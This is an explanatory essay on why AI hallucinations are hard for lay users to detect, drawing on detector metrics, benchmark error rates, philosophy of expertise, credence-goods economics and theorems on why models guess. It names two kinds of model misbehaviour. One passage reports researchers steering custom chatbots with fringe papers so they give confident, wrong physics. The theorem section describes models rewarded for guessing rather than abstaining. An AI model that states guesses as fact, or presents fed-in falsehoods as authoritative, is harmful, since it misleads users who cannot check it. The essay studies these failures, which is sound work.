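# Detecting AI hallucinations when the user cannot judge the answer

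## What a hallucination is and how its detection is measured

A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text one piece at a time, picking each piece from those likely to come next. The same process produces true and false answers, so a false answer can be just as fluent, detailed and confident-sounding as a true one. Detection means telling them apart, either through checking by a person or with a detector, an automatic procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Detection is hard when people ask about something they do not know, because they have nothing to compare the answer with.

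*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses "hallucination" both for output that is factually incorrect and for output that the supplied context does not support. For example, a tenant might give a chatbot a lease with a notice period of 60 days and ask for a summary. A summary that gives 30 days is unfaithful to the lease, even if the law prescribes 30 days. If the lease misstates the law, a faithful summary will repeat the error. The tenant can check whether the summary is faithful by comparing it with the lease, but to check whether it is right about the law, the tenant must first find the law.

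Some errors are also arbitrary, changing when the question is repeated or reworded. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model puts a company's second-quarter profit at $3.7 billion under one wording of the question and at $4.1 billion under another. A person can see that at least one figure is wrong without knowing anything about the company. Other errors are stable, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence. Outdated training data is one likely source. If a central bank has raised its rate to 5.00% since the model was trained, the model may still answer 4.25% every time. Detectors that look for disagreement among repeated answers, such as those based on semantic entropy, can catch arbitrary errors but miss stable ones.

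### What a knowledgeable user has to go on

A lay user here means a person asking about something outside their own expertise, however expert they are elsewhere. A pharmacist who reads that an adult may take 40 grams of paracetamol a day will stop at once, because the usual limit is 4 grams and even a rough idea of it is enough to catch the error. The pharmacist also knows which reference work settles the matter and what mistakes in this field tend to look like, such as a slipped decimal point or a mix-up between two drugs with similar names. When the same pharmacist asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, they lack all three kinds of knowledge and are a lay user.

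Intelligence helps a reader detect hallucinations less than one might expect. An intelligent reader can catch an answer that contradicts itself. But if the answer is consistent and only gives the wrong number of days, reasoning about it won't reveal the error. The reader has to know the correct number, and whether they do depends on which question they asked.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that organizations offer to their customers, patients or staff, describes two ways users can become suspicious of an answer. They may notice something implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what they already know. Or they may know that certain types of content, such as citations, figures, policy terms or medical guidance, are more error-prone or carry higher stakes. Lay users mostly can't rely on the first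 way, but in principle they can still use the second, since a person can know that chatbots invent court cases without knowing any law. It is unclear whether people do this, because none of the studies in the review varied the type of content to find out.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism, verification, and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

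Suppose a traveler asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a discount after her trip. The chatbot's answer is yes, which is wrong. She doubts it and searches the airline's website, but finds a page about a different fare that seems to confirm the answer, so she books. She relied on a false answer even though she was skeptical and tried to verify it. Her brother gets the same answer and believes it, but takes the train because it is cheaper. He did not rely on the answer, but he did not detect the error either. In a case similar to the sister's, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

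Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. If a study finds that fewer people followed wrong answers, the participants may have spotted the errors, or they may have become warier of all answers, including right ones. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

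### Measuring a detector

Ground truth is the known correct answer to a question. A lay user does not have it, and neither does software running when the user asks. Reference-free detection scores an answer without ground truth, using clues such as the model's uncertainty or the consistency of its replies. Researchers still need ground truth to test such a detector. They run it on questions with known answers, keep those answers hidden from it, and then check its scores against them. Every accuracy figure for a detector therefore comes from questions that somebody could already answer, and its performance on other questions has to be extrapolated.

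Most detectors give each answer a score, and the usual measure of how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly picked right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

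Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The common summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

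$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one bin and $n$ is the total number of answers. A bin with average confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure as a guard against confident errors, and it can show that a model is overconfident on some class of questions. But it cannot identify which answers are wrong, and computing it requires ground truth. A model that is right 95% of the time and labels every answer "95% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help the person asking tell right answers from wrong ones.

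To warn users, a detector flags answers that score above a cutoff. Any cutoff produces false alarms, which are correct answers flagged as wrong. The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the right ones will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Only about 30% of those 135 flags are correct, and 10 errors remain among the 865 unflagged answers.

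That is a useful detector. An answer without a flag now has about a 1% chance of being wrong, down from 5%. But a flagged answer is still more likely right than wrong, which is probably not how most people would read a warning. If $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

and it falls quickly as errors become rarer, with the detector itself unchanged:

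| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

At one error per 1,000 answers, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct at ten errors per 1,000, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8% of right answers instead of 10%. With only the two outcomes "flag" and "no flag", the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.85 in every row of the table, because the AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. An expert can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a lay user has to look into each one or start ignoring them.

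### How often current models are wrong

The error rate in that sum is hard to measure. Figures from the past year range from under 1% to over 70%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each test counts.

The most informative public test is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may abstain by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. A language model generated the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score goes up for right answers, goes down for wrong ones and does not change for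 abstentions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy. Fable 5.2's net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) describes this as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

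Gemini 4 Carbon's headline rate of 4.2% is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all questions. It gave a wrong answer to about 4% of those and mostly abstained on the rest. A low rate on this measure does not mean a model knows a lot. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to a small model called LFM3-1.7B.

A user reading an answer wants a different number: the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, this is about 12 in 91, or 13%, for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the rest, so fewer than 5% of its answers were wrong, but it left more questions unanswered.

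These rates come from deliberately hard questions. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that models had largely mastered, then added new ones. Most models therefore score lower than before, and the old and new figures are not comparable. Models have still clearly improved. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

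Newer models do not always abstain more, though. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it missed, up from 63.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, and the net score stayed level. Anthropic reports the same pattern for its Mythos 5.1 model on factual questions without reference material: fewer abstentions than Mythos 5, more right answers and more wrong ones. (Why training rewards guessing is a matter for the theorems.)

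AI developers use other measures in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the error the user had flagged. It reports substantially fewer errors than with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but expects error rates on these hallucination-prone conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use. The results therefore allow a comparison of the two models but not an estimate of how often typical users encounter errors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to *Fortune* (2026) that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about the test, omitting even the number of test items.

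The error rate also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. Aigazine reported results for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. It found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. These figures are consistent, because if each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven or eight claims has roughly a 6% chance of containing an error.

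On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, harder questions raise a model's share of incorrect answers, while caution lowers it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 12.1% incorrect answers and 55.2% "Unsure". If all the other answers were right, about 27% of those the model committed to were wrong. Other tests check whether a model sticks to a document it is given. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience, a test of recall, under factuality next to the leaderboard of the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which scores summaries for statements that the source text does not support. A model can do well on one and badly on the other because recalling a fact and sticking to a text are different skills.

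If the detector from the worked example screened the AA-Omniscience answers, about 55% of the Fable 5.2 answers it flagged would be wrong, compared with at most 29% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures assume that the detector catches 80% of the errors from both models, which is probably too generous. A model that abstains when its answer is uncertain has already removed many of the errors that are easiest to catch, so a larger share of the remaining errors are likely to be stable and confident.

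## Arguments about judging an expert without being one

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a version of the lay user's problem when he asks how anyone could tell a true physician from a pretender. Critias has defined wisdom as a "science of science", a general ability to recognize knowledge and ignorance. Socrates objects that this ability has no subject matter. Someone who had it might see that a physician knows something, but to find out whether that something is medicine, they would have to ask about health and disease and judge whether the answers were true. That takes medical knowledge, so the wise man "would have to be a physician as well as a wise man" (English translation published by Standard Ebooks).

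But Socrates also says that a judge of physicians must consider whether what they do is right, and patients have some evidence of this because they can notice whether they get better. Much of the modern debate is about how much such outside evidence can help someone who cannot assess the claim itself.

### When it is rational to believe what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends believing experts without being able to check them. On his account, a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. The belief can be rational even if the layperson could not repeat the expert's inquiry or understand the evidence. Hardwig considers this better than the alternative, because people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

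Specialists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig holds that a layperson who defers to an expert has no evidence for the claim, only evidence that the expert knows what they are talking about. Later philosophers have replied that a reliable person's word is itself evidence for the claim. Either way, the layperson's belief is only as good as the expert's reasons, and Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to experts must end with someone who has the evidence. A layperson has reason to trust a human expert because the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. A chatbot, however, can state a tenant's notice period without looking anything up. The figure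 may come from something a lawyer wrote or have no source at all, and the sentence can read the same in both cases.

He admits that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. They can ask other experts, but then they depend on those experts. He adds that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own, which is a fair argument for using chatbots. About 87% of the answers that Claude Fable 5.2 gave on AA-Omniscience were right, and a lay user guessing at the same questions would do far worse. But the user can't tell from a good average which answers are wrong. For that, they need evidence that differs between right and wrong answers.

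### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) looks for evidence that a novice could use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it.

He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. In an answer about a rental deposit, "the statute exempts furnished rooms" is esoteric for most tenants, while "your lease began in March" is exoteric. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements. The novice also has trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion, even when they understand each premise.

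Goldman lists five things the novice could use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess or certify experts, evidence of interests and biases, and the experts' track records. A chatbot user usually has one answer and no rival expert, so they have to decide whether to believe it at all.

A novice who cannot follow the substance of a debate between experts can still see whether each one answers the other's points. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may take this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first knows more. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

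Users can learn almost nothing about a chatbot's expertise from its fluency. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that citizens take fluency as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other reliable signs. To show how this can go wrong, they built two customized versions of ChatGPT on GPT-5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an archive of "alternative" science. One set covered gravitational waves and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model.

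Two physicists on the team then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored 6 to 10 and the fringe version scored 0 to 2. The fringe answers were fluent and detailed, and the authors who were not physicists said they could not have told the difference without help. The study shows that very bad physics can be written in the same polished prose as good physics, but it is thin evidence about the public because the team tested no lay readers (later experiments do). It also gives no rate for ordinary hallucinations, because the errors came from deliberate tampering.

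Even Goldman's better sign, winning the exchange, is weak here, because a chatbot can make a competent case for either side when asked. The exoteric parts of an answer, those a layperson can check, are more useful. If a chatbot reads the lease and gets the tenant's own dates wrong, or adds up three months' rent incorrectly, the tenant can catch the error without knowing any law and has some reason to doubt the rest.

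**Agreement.** It seems obvious that two experts who agree are more convincing than one. Goldman shows that this depends on how the second came to agree. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and second expert believing it. How far the two opinions together should move the novice depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

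The left-hand fraction measures how much evidence the first expert's opinion provides alone, and the right-hand fraction measures how much the second adds. If $Y$ believes whatever $X$ believes, as a guru's follower would, the numerator and denominator of the right-hand fraction are both 1, so the second opinion adds nothing. The fraction is also 1 if $Y$ goes along with $X$ 80% of the time whether $X$ is right or wrong. The second opinion helps only if $Y$ is more likely to agree when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong.

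Suppose a user thinks a claim has an even chance of being true. A chatbot would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Once the chatbot asserts it, the chance that it is true rises to 75%. The user then asks a second chatbot, which agrees:

| Second chatbot | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
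| Independent of the first | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Shares most of its errors | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| Repeats whatever it says | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. In at least one case, the size of a guru's following is some evidence about the guru, namely when people choose their guru by checking who has been right before. The formula allows for this, because such followers are more likely to gather around someone who is right. For chatbots the effect is probably small, since people also choose them for price and convenience.

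What the user needs to know is how the second answer came about. Goldman describes two routes that would make it count: the second expert reached the conclusion without going through the first, or examined the first expert's reasons and could have rejected them. A chatbot that looks up the statute has taken a different route from one that answers from memory. Two chatbots that both answer from memory may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. This would be a shared error, and their agreement would hide it. (How often models share errors is something researchers have measured, and the tests of second models take it up.)

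**Appraisals.** Degrees, licenses and professional ratings let a novice rely on the judgment of people who can assess expertise. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers accept. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a credential is a benchmark score.

A patient can infer more from a pharmacist's license than a user can from a language model's test score. A licensed pharmacist is unlikely to be wildly wrong about the paracetamol limit, because pharmacists are trained in such basics and people who know the hard parts of a subject usually know the easy ones. That inference is less safe for a language model. A score is also an average over questions chosen by someone else, and it measures a particular model rather than the product built on it. The fringe chatbots that Collins and colleagues made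 ran on an unmodified GPT-5.1, so a user who looked up that model's scores would have found them impressive, even though the chatbot was almost always wrong on its topic.

**Interests.** If one of two experts has a reason to lie, the novice should lean toward the other. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. He considers information about such interests among the easiest for a novice to get. Biases common to a whole field are much harder to see from outside.

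Most hallucinations serve nobody's interest, so a user who looks only for self-serving answers has no reason to doubt them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, the chatbot's misleading information favored the customer. Users can still reasonably be wary when an insurer's chatbot explains why a claim is not covered.

Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the best source of evidence, although it seems to run into the problem from the *Charmides* that a novice can't tell whether the expert's past answers were right. His solution is that a statement only experts can judge (esoteric) can become one that novices can judge too (exoteric). Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Likewise, a car owner who can't fix an engine can see whether it runs after the repair. An expert who keeps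 getting such things right is probably not guessing, particularly when the question had thousands of possible answers. The novice can then extend some trust to the people that expert trains or recommends.

People come to trust a chatbot's next answer because earlier ones worked, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula that gave the right total. One problem with this is sample size. To be 95% confident that a chatbot's error rate on some kind of question is below 5%, a user would need 59 correct answers in a row. Another problem is that users learn the truth about only some answers, and an error that nobody noticed looks like a success.

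The third is that a good record on one topic may be weak evidence of reliability on the next. Collins and colleagues found this within a single branch of physics. Ordinary ChatGPT did well on common questions about gravitational waves. But the team also asked several chatbots to write up an impossible discovery, in which the LIGO observatory detects a neutron star of ten solar masses circling a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. Newer models may catch both mistakes, but the user's experience with the old model would then be out of date too.

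Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether novices who try to settle conflicts between experts will reliably end up with better justified beliefs. That pessimism seems mostly right for single chatbot answers. Appraisals and track records can help a person choose which model to use, but of the five sources, only mistakes a novice can spot and an independent second answer help much in judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

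### Goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied the same problem in markets, where sellers have a motive to be dishonest. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for things like car repairs and medical treatment, where the buyer may never learn whether the purchase was the right one. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell that a cheaper repair would have worked.

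Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace the problem to the seller knowing more than the customer and to it being cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One plausible explanation is that surgeons propose fewer unnecessary operations to people who can judge the proposal.

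Many chatbot answers are credence goods, meaning that users cannot judge their quality even after using them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, and the tenant lets the matter drop, the tenant will probably never discover the error. How buyers and sellers handle this problem in other markets is therefore relevant.

Liability does the most to make markets for expert services efficient, at least in the laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 people play buyers and sellers for money. Only the seller learned whether the buyer needed the cheap treatment or the expensive one. Some versions of the game had a liability rule, which made sellers provide a treatment that was good enough, and some had a verifiability rule, which made them charge for the treatment they had actually provided. In theory, either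 rule should have made the market efficient, but liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before had little effect, and competition lowered prices but made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

Those sellers always knew what the buyer needed, so an incentive to be honest was enough. A company that runs a chatbot does not know which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Holding the company liable, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, cannot make it withhold errors it has not detected, but it does give the company a reason to pay for better checks or have the chatbot abstain more often.

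Buyers can protect themselves by seeking a second opinion, but the difficulty of getting one matters. Chiu and Karni model a market with two suppliers and customers who differ in how burdensome they find it to seek another opinion and to wait for service. They find no equilibrium without fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honest markets are possible under other conditions, one of which is that customers are all alike. Asking another chatbot takes seconds, so the effort is no longer much of an obstacle. But the second chatbot can often draw only on what it learned in training, unlike a second mechanic, who can inspect the same car.

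Separating diagnosis from sale removes the motive to recommend too much, which is why some countries do not let doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. A traveler can do something similar by checking an airline chatbot's answer about refunds with a consumer organization. It is harder to separate a chatbot's answer from its assessment of that answer, because the same model supplies both when a user asks "are you sure?"

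### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Hardwig's layperson can neither find the answer nor check it. These are different abilities, and for some questions checking takes much less expertise than finding. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a minute with pencil and paper, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess. A user can likewise check a setting that is supposed to stop a printer from jamming by trying it. In mathematics, software can now check proofs that very few people could have found or even followed.

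This is the best reply to Socrates. Whether a lay user can check an answer depends on the question as well as the user, so people can sometimes ask for an answer in a form they can check. For example, a tenant who could not have found the relevant section of the housing law may be able to read it once the chatbot has given the section number.

But these checks have limits, which affect many of the questions that matter most. A repair that worked was sufficient, but it may not have been necessary. Some tests reveal a mistake only after the harm is done, so nobody should find out whether 40 grams of paracetamol is a safe dose by taking it. Negative answers are also hard to check. If a chatbot tells the tenant that the law makes no exception for their case, the tenant cannot confirm this by reading one section, because the exception might be in another section or in a court ruling. A tenant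 who reads the right section may also misunderstand it.

### Knowing that one does not know

Unlike Goldman's novice, real users may not know that they are novices. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with little skill often don't realize it. They gave Cornell students tests of humor, logic and grammar and asked them how they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that recognizing a right answer often takes the same knowledge as giving one, an explanation that resembles the argument in the *Charmides*.

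The famous gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can appear even when nobody has more insight than anyone else. The bottom quarter of any group has an average percentile of about 12 by definition. If all students put themselves at the 65th percentile, because people tend to think they are a bit above average, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 53 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar objection in 2002, adding that chance errors in the test scores widen the gap. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared measured and self-rated intelligence in 929 people, using methods meant to avoid these problems, and found little sign that the less able judged themselves less accurately.

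The effect is probably real but smaller than it appears in the original graphs. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated two of the original studies with much larger samples. A model in which weak performers are worse at telling whether their own answers are right fitted the data better than one in which everybody is equally good at it.

In a less famous part of their 1999 work, Kruger and Dunning had a few dozen of the students grade other people's grammar tests. Those who had done badly themselves were worse at telling good tests from bad ones. Their task was closer to a chatbot user's, and the objection about self-ratings does not apply because they were judging someone else's answers.

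## Theorems on why models guess and what a detector must be given

Kruger and Dunning proposed that recognizing a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a mathematical counterpart for language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, linking how often a model produces false statements to how badly it would sort true statements from false ones. They use this link to explain where hallucinations come from, and argue that hallucinations persist because the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

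### Errors from error-free text

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the model with a probability for every possible statement. Models repeat some of the falsehoods in that text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if all the text were true.

The proof uses the model as a judge. Take a test made up of equal parts true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Let $err_{iiv}$ ("is it valid") be the share of the test that this method gets wrong, and let $err$ be the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

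$$err \ge 2 \cdot err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives the statements above the cutoff with their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

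Suppose the text never mentions a person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model has no information to choose between them. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the method counts every date as false. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so $err_{iiv}$ is 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula puts the error rate at 363/364 or higher. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact. If the model has learned the date, $err_{iiv}$ is zero and the formula allows an error rate of zero.

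To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who come up only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The model can only guess at those birthdays, so it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version in 2024 that left out prompts and abstention. In the newer version, if $sr$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once and $N$ is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability

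$$err \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The correction terms matter unless the data set is very large. If $sr$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

This gives lay users a reason to be more suspicious of some kinds of content than others. For example, a date that appeared in one obituary is riskier than the capital of France. References are a big exception. Books and articles usually get mentioned many times, on web pages, in résumés and in other people's reference lists, yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a lower limit and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Their reply is consistent with the theorem, but it means that the theorem does not explain one of the best-known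 kinds of hallucination.

*Innovation* (2026) points to a more basic limit of the 2024 framework, which does not define truth separately from the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this problem by assuming that statements are already divided into valid and false ones.

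The claim that a well-calibrated model has to hallucinate is compatible with *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), which treats hallucination as a form of *mis*calibration. The birthday example shows why. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates represents its ignorance correctly, but the ignorance doesn't show when it prints one of those dates in a sentence that reads like any other. Asking again may reveal it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got July 3, June 15 and January 1. The real date is in the fall. The theorem assumes away falsehoods that a model has picked up from its training text, which are more likely than arbitrary errors like these to stay the same when the question is repeated.

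The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Like any model without errors, it fails the theorem's calibration condition. Developers train models further after pretraining and could in principle teach them to abstain whenever they would have to guess.

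### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the tests that developers use to compare them. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may still score below an answer with factual errors.

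Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and answering pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right:

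| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 ($t$ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, reports results for two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, averaging −0.46 points per question against −2.10 for o4-mini.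 When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate.

Kalai and colleagues then tested a safeguard on four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who went by accuracy would leave the safeguard out. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with an error penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the instructions spelled out the scoring, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

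A user could also put a threshold in a prompt, and the four models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at a penalty of 3. That means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. Newer models may do better, but telling a model to answer only when sure doesn't guarantee that its answers will meet that standard.

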